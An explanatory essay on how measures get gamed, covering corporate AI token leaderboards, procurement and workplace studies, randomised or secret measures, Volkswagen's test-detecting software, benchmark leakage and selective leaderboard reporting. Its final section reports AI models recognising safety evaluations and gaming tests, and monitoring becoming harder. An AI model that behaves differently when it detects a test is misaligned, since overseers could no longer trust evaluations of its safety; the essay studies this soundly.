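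Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) reports that some Amazon employees also used an internal tool to automate unnecessary tasks so that managers would see them using AI. Amazon had told employees that token counts would not affect performance reviews, but several said they thought managers were watching the numbers. A measure can evidently become a target without any formal reward if people believe their boss cares about it.

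Some executives thought that using more tokens caused better work. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive as a result. But one engineer is weak evidence, and the causation could run the other way, since very productive engineers may find more uses for AI. Even if tokens helped him, leaving an agent running overnight on a pointless task wouldn't necessarily help anyone.

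Gil Luria, an analyst, told Roytburg that most people won't try a new way of working without an incentive. A ranking might therefore have helped people get started in the first few weeks. Once everyone has tried the tools on real work, though, the company needs to know whether the extra use improves anything. It could compare token use with the amount of finished work and the number of errors, or give some teams a larger allowance and see whether they get more done.

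Many companies seem to have spent the money before they could answer that question. In June, *The AI tokenmaxxing party is crashing over spiraling costs* (Martindale, 2026) described leaked audio from a consulting firm which suggested that leaders still didn't know whether their AI spending was worthwhile. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Uber had used up its 2026 AI budget in four months. Amazon scrapped its leaderboard, and Meta, Uber and AT&T capped employees' use, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026). In late July, *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) described a backlash against rising costs that had brought no similar rise in productivity. Caps limit the waste, but companies still have to work out which uses of AI are worth paying for.

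### Procurement officers in Pakistan

The best evidence on giving people control comes from the Pakistani province of Punjab, where procurement officers buy paper, cleaning products and other supplies for public offices. Before an officer can pay a supplier, the local branch of the Accountant General's office has to approve the paperwork, and it can delay the payment by asking for more documents. The government's stated goal is value for money, but when researchers asked officers what would harm their careers, the officers named incomplete paperwork much more often than overpaying.

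Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021), in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, worked with the provincial government to test two remedies on about 600 officers in 26 districts. They divided the officers at random into four groups:

- The *autonomy* group received 100,000 rupees (about $1,000) in cash to spend without prior approval. For other purchases, the finance department issued a fixed list of the documents that the Accountant General could demand.
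- The *performance pay* group competed for bonuses. A committee ranked the officers on value for money, and the top 7.5 percent received two months' salary, the next 22.5 percent one month's and the next 45 percent half a month's.
- Another group received both.
- The control group carried on as before.

The bonuses began in the first year and the autonomy in the second. The researchers compared the prices that officers paid for 25 standard goods, using detailed records to make sure the goods were comparable. Random visits to check the records found no misreporting.

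Autonomy alone reduced prices by 9 percent, with no loss of quality. Performance bonuses alone reduced them by 3 percent, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero, and adding bonuses to autonomy brought no further saving. The bonuses may still have been worth paying, because small savings on each purchase add up. The researchers estimated a 45 percent return on the cost of the bonuses.

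The effects varied widely between districts. Some branches of the Accountant General approved purchases throughout the year, while others left many until just before officers would lose their unspent budgets. Under the slowest branches, autonomy reduced prices by up to 20 percent and bonuses had no effect. Under the fastest, autonomy had no effect but bonuses reduced prices by 6 percent.

Bandiera and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which officers and the monitors who approve their purchases can each be good or bad. A bad officer or monitor is either corrupt or so slow that suppliers charge more. The table shows the model's illustrative prices, where 100 is the lowest price a supplier would accept.

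| | Good monitor | Bad monitor | No monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good officer | 100 | 135 | 100 |
| Bad officer | 113 | 138 | 123 |

Suppose a bonus makes a bad officer behave like a good one. Under a good monitor, the bonus lowers the price from 113 to 100. Under a bad monitor, it lowers the price only from 138 to 135, because the officer doesn't control most of the price. Removing a bad monitor lowers the price with either kind of officer. But removing a good monitor from a bad officer raises it from 113 to 123, so autonomy does harm if the officers are worse than the people who check them.

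The experiment is strong evidence that rewards achieve little when people can't control the result. It is weaker evidence about gaming, because it measured prices and not how often officers gamed the paperwork. The conditions also favoured autonomy. The goods were standard, so anyone could compare prices afterwards. The cash was only about a tenth of a typical officer's budget, and auditors still examined the spending after the year ended. An officer with the same freedom over a road-building contract could steal more and would be harder to catch.

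### Civil servants in Nigeria and Ghana

Evidence from other governments covers more varied work but shows cause and effect less clearly. *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2018) compared a survey of how Nigerian public organisations managed their staff with independent engineers' assessments of how much of each project was complete, across 4,700 projects. Organisations that gave officials more autonomy completed more of their projects, while those that relied more on incentives and monitoring completed less. *Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness* (Rasul, Rogger and Williams) found the same pattern in 3,600 projects in Ghana.

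These management practices were not assigned at random, so a ministry might monitor its staff closely because its projects are already failing, or trust them because its projects are easy. The findings agree with the Punjab experiment about autonomy, but they are too weak to justify abolishing monitoring, especially since bonuses in Punjab worked where the monitors did their job promptly.

### Agreeing on results and leaving the method free

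Amazon's leaders try to learn what causes each result, and set hundreds of goals for the activities involved. Dan Davies would rather they let teams choose their own methods. In *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, he borrows the idea of a "resource bargain" from Stafford Beer, a British management theorist. In a resource bargain, a manager and a team agree on what the team will deliver and what resources it may use, and the team decides how to do the work.

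Davies argues that a resource bargain avoids Goodhart's law because the manager cares directly about both sides of it. When people undermine a measure that is only a proxy for the result, they may be trying to get their work done despite a manager's interference. Under a resource bargain, only the team needs to know what causes the result, while Amazon's system requires the executives to know too.

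Amazon uses "input" to mean an activity that should cause a good result, so more is usually better, while Davies uses it to mean a resource the team uses up, so less is better. Tokens are an input in Davies's sense, and the leaderboards rewarded employees for using more of something their companies had to pay for. A resource bargain would instead have given each team a token budget and judged the team on its finished work.

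Davies admits that few managers can hand over a problem to a team they completely trust. Measuring the result is also harder than his argument implies. One of his readers replied that even in his smallpox example, officials can count only the cases they detect, so they could lower the number by testing less. The Punjab model also shows what a bad officer does with more freedom. A resource bargain therefore needs someone independent to check the result.

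Davies recommends that managers who have to rely on imperfect measures use several overlapping ones, replace them regularly, and use them to decide what to investigate rather than whom to punish. A contributor to Commoncog's forum gives a reason for replacing measures even if nobody cheats. Once people start working to improve a measure, it will either improve until it can't improve further and stops providing new information, stay where it is because people have no influence over it, or get worse because something stronger is working against them. The contributor concludes that managers should review their measures on a regular schedule and drop the ones that no longer help with a decision.

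This goes too far for measures that guard against harm. A hospital whose infection rate has been low for years learns little from each new figure, but if it stops counting, it may not notice when infections rise. Amazon's compromise is to drop a measure from the executives' meeting but keep it in a department's own review. Replacing measures also makes it harder to compare years.

### Unknown causes, outside shocks and the cost of slack

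Finding the inputs that drive a result can be very difficult because many things change in a company at once. Chin describes how a team might judge a marketing campaign that it expects to increase sales within five months. When nothing has happened by then, the team waits two more months, sees some of the figures start to rise, and decides the campaign has worked. It may be right, but if a team can extend its own deadline, almost any campaign will eventually coincide with a good month. It would be more convincing to run the campaign in one country and compare the results with those in similar countries without it.

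Events outside the organisation's control can also distort the weekly check. Suppose keeping more products in stock raises a retailer's sales by 2 percent, but a recession reduces them by 10 percent in the same quarter. Sales fall by about 8 percent, and executives who look only at the total may abandon a useful input, just as they may keep a useless one during a boom. Rewarding people for inputs at least protects them from bad luck, since a warehouse manager can keep goods in stock during a recession. But this protection lasts only as long as the input causes the result.

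Slack reduces output at first, and the benefit comes later. If the factory's crew spends 5 percent of its time on improvements, the line has to become about 5.3 percent more productive before output is back where it started. Until then, the crew will miss its quota more often and be under more pressure to hide the shortfall, so a manager who gives people time to improve also has to lower the quota for a while. The reviews take time too. Amazon regards its weekly meeting as the most expensive one it holds, and Chin needed months to see results from a much smaller version with 47 measures.

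A company can often wait for these benefits and see fairly soon whether they arrive. This may be why Chin doubts that his principles would work for broad social policy. Amazon could replace its count of product pages within weeks of noticing that sales had not risen. A ministry that changes how schools teach reading may wait years to learn whether children read better, and by then schools will have hired staff and bought books to suit the old measure. The officials in Punjab, Nigeria and Ghana had narrower tasks, such as buying paper or completing a building, and outsiders could check how well they did them.

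## Giving affected people a say in what is measured

People can have a say in what is measured by choosing the measures, setting their weights, or supplying the judgements they are based on, as patients do when they fill in a survey. A procurement officer who can buy paper without waiting for approval has control over his work, but he has a say in the measure only if he also helps decide whether the government judges him on price, quality or speed of delivery.

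Patients, pupils and residents should be heard as well as the people being measured, because they live with the results and often want something different. England's four-hour target, for example, counted waiting time from when patients entered the hospital. That helped hospitals, but patients waiting in ambulances outside would have wanted the count to start sooner. Officials who consulted only hospital staff might never have learned this.

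### What affected people know

People who do the work being measured, or depend on it, often know where a measure fails to reflect its goal. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a model that used medical records to predict strokes. Some of the best predictors were an accidental injury, a benign breast lump and a colonoscopy, none of which makes sense as a risk factor. The records showed a stroke only if the patient had gone to a doctor, had the right tests and received the right billing code, so the model had mostly learned to find people who use health care a lot. A patient who stays at home because she can't afford the fee or find childcare could have told the researchers who was missing from their data.

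Affected people can also report harm that the measure misses. In the early years of the four-hour target, official figures showed that 90 percent of patients were seen in time, but only 69 percent of patients surveyed said they had been. Patients misjudge times, and some may have counted from the moment their ambulance stopped, so the survey doesn't prove that hospitals falsified anything. But the gap is a good reason to investigate.

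Thomas and Uminsky think the problem of gaming measures is worse in AI because developers build most AI systems by optimising a number. One of their examples is YouTube, where Google treated hours watched as a sign that viewers were happy with what they found. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, says this rewarded conspiracy theories, because viewers who believe the rest of the media is lying keep watching YouTube. Viewers may be able to tell whether they are satisfied or hooked, which Google can't determine from hours watched.

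Thomas and Uminsky propose that developers use several metrics together, combine them with people's own accounts, and involve those the system will affect most, starting with the design of the metrics. They quote the data scientist Chris Wiggins, who argues that a company can't foresee everything its users will experience, and so can't know in advance which numbers would capture it. This is a sensible argument for interviewing users, but the evidence behind the proposals is mostly about metrics that failed, and includes no comparison between a metric chosen with the affected people and one chosen without them.

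### Work groups that build their own measures

Evidence of that kind comes mainly from workplaces. The psychologist Robert Pritchard and his colleagues developed the Productivity Measurement and Enhancement System (ProMES), in which a work group builds the measures that it will then be measured by. David (2003), in *Identifying the Factors that Contribute to the Effectiveness*, a thesis that Pritchard supervised, explains the steps:

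1. A team of five to eight people, including workers, supervisors and a facilitator or two, writes down the group's objectives.
2. The team chooses indicators that show how well the group is meeting each objective.
3. For each indicator, it draws a curve that converts every level of performance into points, according to how much that level is worth to the organisation.
4. Management approves the system.
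5. After a baseline period, the group receives regular reports of its points and meets to discuss how to improve.

The curves are the unusual part. In David's example, a group gains 67 points by raising its billable hours from 30 to 35 but only 15 by going from 40 to 45. Training a first associate is worth 30 points, and training a third is worth 5. A group with 30 hours and two trained associates should therefore work on its hours, and a group with 40 hours and no trained associates should start training. Because the hours curve flattens, a group also gains less and less by inflating its hours.

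David reports that across 55 projects, groups' scores rose by an average of 1.42 standard deviations after feedback began. The standard deviation here is how much a group's own score varies from one period to the next, so for a group whose monthly score typically varied by 20 points, the average rise would be about 28 points. Results ranged from a fall of 2.5 standard deviations to a rise of 5.3. In David's own sample of 62 groups, the average rise was 1.14.

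*The Productivity Measurement And Enhancement System* (Pritchard, Harrell and colleagues, 2008), a later meta-analysis, combined 83 field studies. It found large improvements, some lasting for years, in many countries and kinds of work. The size of the improvement was related to several conditions, including the quality of the feedback, how closely the group had followed the original method, and how centralised the organisation was.

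These results are impressive, but the group had helped to design the score that rose. If a group picked indicators that were easy to raise, its score would go up whether or not the organisation gained anything. The main safeguard against this is management's approval, which depends on how well management knows the work.

### Thirty-four technicians at a bottling plant

*Why do employees take more initiatives to improve their performance* (Groen, Wouters and Wilderom, 2012) describes work with all 34 maintenance technicians at a Dutch drinks company. The head of bottling chose four themes that mattered to the company: energy use, material losses, planned maintenance and machine failures. The technicians split into four groups, one for each theme. They first wrote down ideas for improving the work, then considered what to measure. At the next meeting, a researcher presented a prototype of each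 measure, filled with real data, and the technicians corrected it.

The technicians' corrections relied on knowledge the designer didn't have. The first version of the electricity measure included equipment that wasn't in the bottling department. It also included a forklift charging station, which used the same amount of electricity every month and so made real changes harder to see. The technicians had the equipment and the charging station removed from the measure.

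Two of the groups never got their measures, because the company's computer system couldn't produce the data and senior managers didn't want to pay to change it. The other two produced five measures, with mixed results.

| Measure | Before | After | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottles rejected as under-filled, line 4 | 0.5% | 0.2% | Technicians saw that other lines did better, and overhauled theirs |
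| Water use, all lines | 0.5% better than target | 18% better than target | Technicians learned what energy and water were costing the department |
| Compressed air, line 5 | 10,556 m³ a month | 5,518 m³ a month | The line was rarely running, so they looked for leaks |
| Electricity, all lines | – | No improvement | Technicians said they had no influence over it |
| Empty bottles rejected | – | Small improvement on three of four lines | Nobody was seen discussing it or working on it |

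Line 4's rejection rate had been high for five months and then stayed low for seven, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The last row is more troubling, because if empty-bottle rejections fell without anyone trying to reduce them, something other than the new measures was improving the department's figures. It may have been fear of losing jobs. In October 2008, just as the measures were coming into use, the company announced that it would cut a tenth of its staff, including about 11 of the 39 maintenance jobs. Groen and colleagues reasonably argue that the other improvements were much larger and came soon after the technicians started using the measures, but they had no comparison group.

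Taking part also seemed to make people believe the numbers. When under-filling got worse on line 3, the technicians accepted the figures and started fixing the line. Their manager, who had not attended the sessions, dismissed the same figures because he wrongly thought that a line couldn't run efficiently while under-filling its bottles. This comparison involves only one manager and one line.

### Participation or feedback?

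The technicians received regular figures on their work for the first time, and they also had a say in which figures were used. ProMES also combines feedback with a say in the measures. Perhaps the feedback alone explains the results, and managers could get the same results by designing the measures themselves.

David's data partly support this view. Groups that received better feedback improved more (a correlation of 0.32), but groups with more participation did not (−0.16, not statistically significant). Every ProMES group helps design its measures, so David could compare more participation only with less, not with none. His participation scale was also unreliable, and facilitators filled in the questionnaires instead of the workers. A 1994 review by John Wagner, which David cites, found that participation in general had a small positive effect on performance, with correlations between 0.15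 and 0.25. Even a correlation of 0.25 would account for only about 6 percent of the variation in performance.

The most direct test of participation took place among technicians who repaired photocopiers for a Dutch supplier. *Participation in the design of performance management systems* (Kleingeld, van Tuijl and Algera, 2004) compared a group that helped design its ProMES system, a group that had the system explained and was persuaded to accept it, and a control group. Both groups with the system improved significantly more than the control group, so feedback helped even technicians who had no part in the design. The group that took part in the design improved significantly more than the group that didn't, and found the feedback more useful. The researchers did not assign technicians at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but this is still the best evidence that participation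 has a benefit beyond that of the feedback itself.

A survey of 95 employees in various organisations and 88 of their managers gives weak support for the same conclusion (Groen, Wilderom and Wouters, 2017, *High Job Performance Through Co-Developing Performance Measures With Employees*). Employees who felt they had influenced their measures thought the measures were better. Those who thought so felt more able to do their jobs well, and their managers rated them higher. The effect along this path was tiny. Each extra point of influence, on a seven-point scale, went with an increase of about 0.02 points in the manager's rating. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since managers may consult their best employees most.

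Groen and colleagues expect participation to reduce gaming, because people who are treated fairly want to be fair in return, and because measures built on detailed knowledge of the work leave fewer loopholes. Both arguments are plausible, but the survey did not measure gaming, and the study at the bottling plant did not test them either. The researchers promised the technicians from the start that managers would not use the measures to evaluate them, so the technicians had little reason to cheat. If the company had later tied bonuses to under-filled bottles, the people who designed that measure would have known best how to game it.

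### Easy measures, missing voices and conflicting goals

People who choose their own measures may choose ones they already do well on, or leave out work that would make them look bad. Some of the bottling technicians could imagine colleagues resenting improvements, because the company would need fewer people if the machines ran too well. Groups in ProMES also prefer indicators they can control. This is fair to the workers, but it can leave out things that matter to customers and depend on several departments.

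The usual answer is to let management set the boundaries, as the head of bottling did with his four themes. This keeps the measures tied to the company's goals, but it also lets managers veto an indicator that would embarrass them. David warns that managers in highly centralised organisations may change so much of the system that workers no longer see it as theirs.

Customers had no part in designing the measures at the bottling plant. The people affected by a measure are harder to consult than a department of 34, because there are more of them, they don't know each other, and most have little time. Those who take part may be the best organised rather than the worst affected. A hospital can invite a patients' association to its meetings, but someone who gave up and went home without seeing a doctor probably doesn't belong to one. Thomas and Uminsky recommend a list of questions from the Markkula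 Center, an ethics institute, one of which asks whose interests the designers have "simply assumed, rather than actually consulted". This question can help identify who has been left out, but someone still has to find those people and consult them.

Consultation is slow even when everyone works in the same building. The bottling study took about 200 hours of meetings, including the research interviews, to produce five working measures. That is about 40 hours of meetings per measure, without multiplying by the number of people in each meeting. A researcher also spent about three days a week at the plant. This may be worth the time for a measure that a company will use for years, but it is too slow for a team that needs one within days.

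More discussion can also reveal that people want incompatible things. In Manheim's example, education might aim at a pupil's future research, satisfaction with life, fitness for a job, curiosity or ability to take part in public life. If committee members want different things, there may be no measure that rises with all their goals. Suppose commuters want a faster bus and frail residents want a stop near their homes. Removing stops raises the bus's average speed, so a speed target serves the commuters at the residents' expense, while a target for the number of stops does the reverse.

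Manheim recommends structured discussion followed by a compromise that everyone finds acceptable, even if it is nobody's first choice. He thinks a measure that hides the conflict is often worse than no measure. In the bus example, consultation can't remove the conflict, but it can help the council decide how to trade journey time against walking distance. The council could publish both measures and then make that decision openly.

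### Combining people's answers without rewarding exaggeration

Sometimes the disagreement is about one number, such as how much of a hospital's score should depend on waiting times. Suppose five people want the weight to be 10, 20, 30, 40 and 90 percent. If the designer takes the mean, the weight will be 38 percent. The person who wants 40 can get it by asking for 50, which raises the total from 190 to 200.

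The others can exaggerate too. Once everyone exaggerates as far as it helps them, the three who want less than 40 ask for 0 and the other two ask for 100. The mean is then 40, and the designer has learned very little about what anyone wants.

The median, the middle answer when the answers are put in order, is 30. The person who wants 40 can ask for 50 or 100, and the median will still be 30. If he asks for 25, the median falls to 25, which he likes less. The person who wants 10 can't gain by misstating what he wants either, since asking for 0 changes nothing and asking for more than 30 moves the median further from 10.

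This works if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has one preferred value and likes other values less the further they are from it. In *On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness* (1980), the economist Hervé Moulin showed that, under this condition, the only rules that treat everyone alike and give nobody a reason to lie are the median and versions of it in which the designer adds fixed votes. For instance, a health ministry that wanted waiting times to count for more could add two fixed votes at 50. The median of the seven numbers would be 40, and still nobody would gain by exaggerating.

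The condition can fail if, for example, a doctor replaces the person who wanted 40. She thinks waiting times should count for 50 percent or not at all, because a small weight would require just as much paperwork without any benefit. If she honestly asks for 50, the median is 30. If she asks for 0, the median drops to 20, which she may prefer because it is closer to 0.

When people set several weights at once, the medians may not add up to the intended total. If three people divide 100 points among three measures, and each gives 60 to a different favourite and 20 to each of the others, the median for every measure is 20, so the weights add up to 60 instead of 100. Scaling them up can give people a reason to exaggerate again.

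A group can still shift the median by bringing more people. Suppose one of five people asks for a weight of 10, and hospital managers who want that weight send four colleagues who agree. Five of the nine answers will then be 10, and so will the median. The designer therefore has to decide who gets a vote before choosing how to count the votes.

The median is the wrong way to summarize reports of harm. If one patient in five spends the night on a trolley in a corridor, the median survey answer will still be that all is well, because most patients had a bed. A hospital that wants to learn about such cases has to count them separately and read what the patients wrote.

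## Keeping the measure hidden, random or undecided

People who know exactly how a measure works, as the bottling technicians did, are well placed to game it. A designer who worries about this can hold back part of the rule until the work is finished, in one of three ways:

- **Secrecy:** the designer settles on a measure in advance but doesn't reveal its details.
- **Randomisation:** the designer tells people what the possible measures or weights are, then lets chance pick among them.
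- **After-the-fact choice:** the designer picks the measure, or the weights, once the results are in.

Gaming a measure is only worth the effort if people can expect a reward for it. Secrecy removes the information they need, since a pupil can't memorise the answers to forty questions without knowing which forty the examiner will ask. Randomisation makes the reward uncertain. If a memorised essay gains a pupil 20 marks on one of five possible questions, and the examiner picks the question at random, the essay is worth only 4 marks on average. If the designer chooses the measure afterwards, they can first look for signs of gaming and then ignore any measure that people gamed.

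Keeping a measure hidden, random or undecided works only if people know the goal. Pupils who don't know the exam questions can still study the subject, but as Manheim points out, an exam on an unknown subject gives them no reason to study anything in particular.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study every part of a subject if they couldn't predict which part the examiners would test. In 2004 Bevan and Hood made the same argument about English hospitals, which were gaming a published list of precisely defined indicators. Bevan and Hood wanted more randomness in the assessment, even though it would make the system less transparent.

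### Ten hours and two tasks

Suppose an employee has ten hours to divide between two tasks, and his output on each task equals the square root of the hours he spends on it. One hour produces 1 unit and four hours produce 2, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. The employer wants the highest total output, and the employee wants the highest test score.

| What the employer announces | Hours on task one | Hours on task two | Total output | Tests to run |
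|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test will cover task one | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 1 |
| A coin toss will decide which task the test covers | 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 1 |
| Tests will cover both tasks, each with half the weight | 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 2 |

If he spends *a* hours on task one and *b* on task two, his average score under the coin toss is ½√*a* + ½√*b*, which is highest when he splits his time equally. Moving one hour from task two to task one would then reduce total output from 4.47 to 4.45.

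When the employer announces both tests at half weight, the employee has the same sum to maximise and makes the same choice. So the coin toss doesn't produce better work than full testing, but the employer has to run only one test. The saving is larger when there is more to test, which is why an exam can cover a hundred topics with ten questions, and why the engineers in Gujarat could repeat only a random fifth of the auditors' readings.

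Random selection also brings luck into the result, which people may reasonably call unfair. In the example, an employee who splits his time equally scores 2.24 however the coin lands, so only someone who gambled on one task faces much risk. Luck matters more in exams. A pupil who knows 60 of 100 topics will average 6 out of 10 on a ten-question paper, but the standard deviation is about 1.5 questions, or 15 percentage points, so two pupils who know equally much could easily score 4 and 8. With forty questions, the standard deviation falls to about 6 percentage points. Asking more questions therefore makes a random test fairer, but it also reduces the savings.

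The employee also has to believe that the draw is random. If the last six tests all covered task one, he will probably spend his ten hours on task one whatever the employer promises.

### When vagueness beats a published formula

In the example above, the employee splits his time because extra hours on the same task bring less and less. Ederer and colleagues analysed a harder case, in which each worker finds one task easier than the other and the employer doesn't know which.

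In a simplified version, suppose an hour on task one always adds 1.1 points for this employee, and an hour on task two always adds 1. If the employer pays $0.50 per point on both tasks, an hour earns him $0.55 on task one and $0.50 on task two, so he spends all ten hours on task one and earns $5.50. The employer could correct this by paying more for task two, but that would give a colleague with the opposite strength another reason to keep spending all her time on task two.

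Now suppose the employer tosses a coin after the work is done to choose one task, and pays a dollar per point on that task and nothing on the other. An employee who still spends ten hours on task one will earn either $11 or nothing. If he doesn't mind risk, he will still choose this, because his average pay is still $5.50. If he dislikes risk, he will split his time between the tasks. For example, if his satisfaction is the square root of his pay, his best choice is to spend about 5.2 hours on task one and 4.8 on task two, which earns him about $5.76 or $4.76.

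He would have preferred the published formula, though. The employer would need to pay about 5 percent more per point to leave him as satisfied as before, and in return would get balanced work from both kinds of employee.

The model by Ederer and colleagues follows this logic. They proved that no published formula of this simple kind can get both types of worker to put effort into both tasks, even if the employer lets workers choose from a menu of formulas. A random choice between two formulas can. But the uncertainty always has a cost, and some published formula will do better if any of these conditions holds:

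- the worker has no private knowledge about which task is easier for him;
- he isn't worried enough about risk to hedge;
- the employer doesn't gain much from having effort on both tasks.

Randomisation beats every published formula of this kind when workers only slightly prefer one task to the other, when they strongly dislike risk and the measures contain little error, or when the errors in the two measures are small or move together. Errors matter because a formula that counts both measures lets a lucky error in one offset an unlucky error in the other. A random formula that relies mostly on one measure loses some of this protection.

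These results are mathematical and were not tested on real employees. They depend heavily on people disliking risk, which makes the argument weaker for large organisations. A company with two hundred branches can let every branch gamble on its favourite task and expect the wins and losses to average out. Bevan and Hood's proposal is more plausible for a hospital manager who could lose his job after one bad result.

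### Choosing the measure afterwards

Choosing the weights after the work is done can encourage balanced effort in much the same way, because people don't know them while they work. It can also weaken their motivation. Someone who learns in December which numbers counted had no chance to correct his mistakes in March, and Manheim notes that delayed rewards may motivate people less than immediate feedback.

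One compromise is to publish all the possible measures, report on them during the year, and leave only their weights undecided. Manheim suggests that the designer announce the procedure in advance and give the final decision to somebody with no stake in it. For example, a university could tell researchers that it will consider five measures when it decides on permanent posts, and that a committee from another university will discard any that people seem to have manipulated. A researcher who asks friends to cite his papers then risks getting no credit for citations. But if the committee discards citations for everyone, it also penalises researchers who earned theirs honestly.

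The person who chooses the measure afterwards can also favour friends, and can usually find a respectable reason. A public draw from a published list avoids this, because nobody controls the outcome. But a draw can't respond to evidence of gaming, so the designer has to decide which is the greater danger: that those being measured will manipulate the measure, or that the judges will play favourites.

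### How secrets wear out

The magazine U.S. News ranks American law schools, and Ederer and colleagues describe how the schools gamed its published formula. Schools cut their number of full-time students to raise the median test score of those who remained, and created jobs for their graduates to improve their employment figures. In 2010 U.S. News signalled that it would stop fully disclosing its methods.

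That kind of secret is hard to keep. The ranking had four main components, with weights of 40, 25, 20 and 15 percent. If a school can find or estimate the component scores of two hundred competitors, it can compare those scores with the published results and work out the weights with ordinary statistics. Even without the data, a dean can notice which changes moved their school up the list.

Secrecy therefore works best for a measure that the designer uses once and then replaces, as exam boards do when they write new questions each year. Manheim adds that secrecy also suits designers who want to learn something rather than motivate people, because they don't need to show anyone the results. A hospital that secretly times a sample of calls to learn how long callers wait can keep its method private longer than one that pays bonuses based on those times.

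### Volkswagen and the laboratory cycle

Hiding how a score is calculated does not prevent gaming if the measured party can tell when it is being tested. It can behave well during the test and go back to normal afterwards.

Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected when they were being tested for emissions. Regulators ran the tests in laboratories, where the car stood on rollers while a driver followed a published speed pattern. The software monitored signs such as the speed, how long the engine had been running, the air pressure and the position of the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is on rollers. When the signs matched a test, the software ran the exhaust controls fully, and it cut them back on the road.

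Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by putting portable instruments in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Their results, published in 2014, showed that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both cars had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly met the limit on the road, so the standard was achievable. The US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating in September 2015, and the company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

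Other manufacturers exploited the predictable test in less blatant ways. Europe's laboratory test took place at 20 to 30 degrees Celsius, and some cars reduced their exhaust cleaning in colder weather. The manufacturers said this protected the engine.

The European Union responded by adding a road test to the laboratory one. From September 2017, new diesel models had to pass a drive of 90 to 120 minutes through towns and on country roads and motorways, with instruments attached to the exhaust. The rules are public, but the route, traffic and weather vary, so the software has no fixed pattern to detect. The simplest way to pass is to build a car that stays reasonably clean in normal driving.

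The limit for new diesel cars was 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. Before the change, 15 early models built to that standard emitted about seven times the limit on average in road tests compiled by the International Council on Clean Transportation. The first version of the official road test permitted 168 milligrams, partly to allow for errors in the portable instruments. The German motoring club ADAC later found that diesels approved under the new rules emitted about three quarters less nitrogen oxides than the generation before. The road test probably caused much of the drop, though Europe introduced a more demanding laboratory cycle at the same time, and manufacturers had just seen what the scandal cost Volkswagen.

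A road test still has predictable limits. The European rules restrict the temperature, altitude and driving style of the test, and a car may pollute more outside those ranges. Manufacturers also arrange the approval tests, so national authorities now have to check a sample of cars already on the market.

### Private test sets and AI leaderboards

Developers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are sets of scored questions or tasks. If the questions appear on the internet, they can end up in the text that developers use to train a new system. The system may then repeat memorised answers, much like the pupils in Texarkana. Companies also have a commercial reason to raise their scores on the best-known benchmarks. *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that developers and their models learn to "perform for the test" without necessarily becoming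 safer or more useful.

Many designers of AI benchmarks keep some or all of their questions private. This prevents models from memorising the questions by accident, but each use still exposes them, because a company that runs its model on its own computers can record everything the model receives. Designers can ask companies not to keep the questions. They can also replace the questions regularly, but this costs money and makes it harder to compare this year's model with last year's.

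Private questions also give the people who hold them a lot of power. Outsiders can't check whether the questions are sensible or the official answers are correct. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that a private firm that runs evaluations may also do business with the companies whose models it ranks. In January 2025 the research group Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and could see most of the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch held back for checking. OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, but its competitors didn't have the same access, and most readers of OpenAI's scores hadn't known about the arrangement.

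A designer can reduce this problem by letting an independent auditor inspect the test and by publishing questions that are no longer in use. The designer can also publish a digital fingerprint of the test file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. When the questions later become public, anyone can use the code to confirm that they are the original ones.

Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, has no fixed list of questions. Visitors write their own question, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one, so there is no answer key to leak and voters can't favour a famous name. But Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most.

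Here the measured party chooses after the fact, which defeats the purpose of leaving the choice until then. The best of ten scores tends to be a lucky one, as with the top-scoring hospital. If luck alone gives each score a standard deviation of 20 points, the top score among ten equally good versions will be about 31 points too high on average. The site's rating formula relies on the published results being a fair sample, which they aren't if the company has dropped the bad ones.

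In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. A lead of that size on the Arena means that voters should prefer the model in about 64 percent of comparisons. The researchers also submitted several versions of their own to the real site and found that a developer could gain even when the versions were identical. When the versions differ, some of the gain is real, because trying several and keeping the best is a normal way to develop a product. The site could keep that benefit and remove most of the bias by testing the chosen version again with new votes and publishing only the second score.

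### AI systems that recognise tests

Keeping the questions private doesn't help if a model can tell that it is taking a test. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*. It matters most in safety tests, which are meant to show how a model behaves when it has a chance to cheat or cause harm. The scenarios are usually invented, and models often write this in their reasoning before they answer.

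Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has become much more common. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a 2025 talk, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, put the rate at 1 to 2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and at 20.6 percent for some later experimental models. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

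On 2 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which draws on its tests of models before their release. In 96 percent of runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to the Chinese news article *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026).

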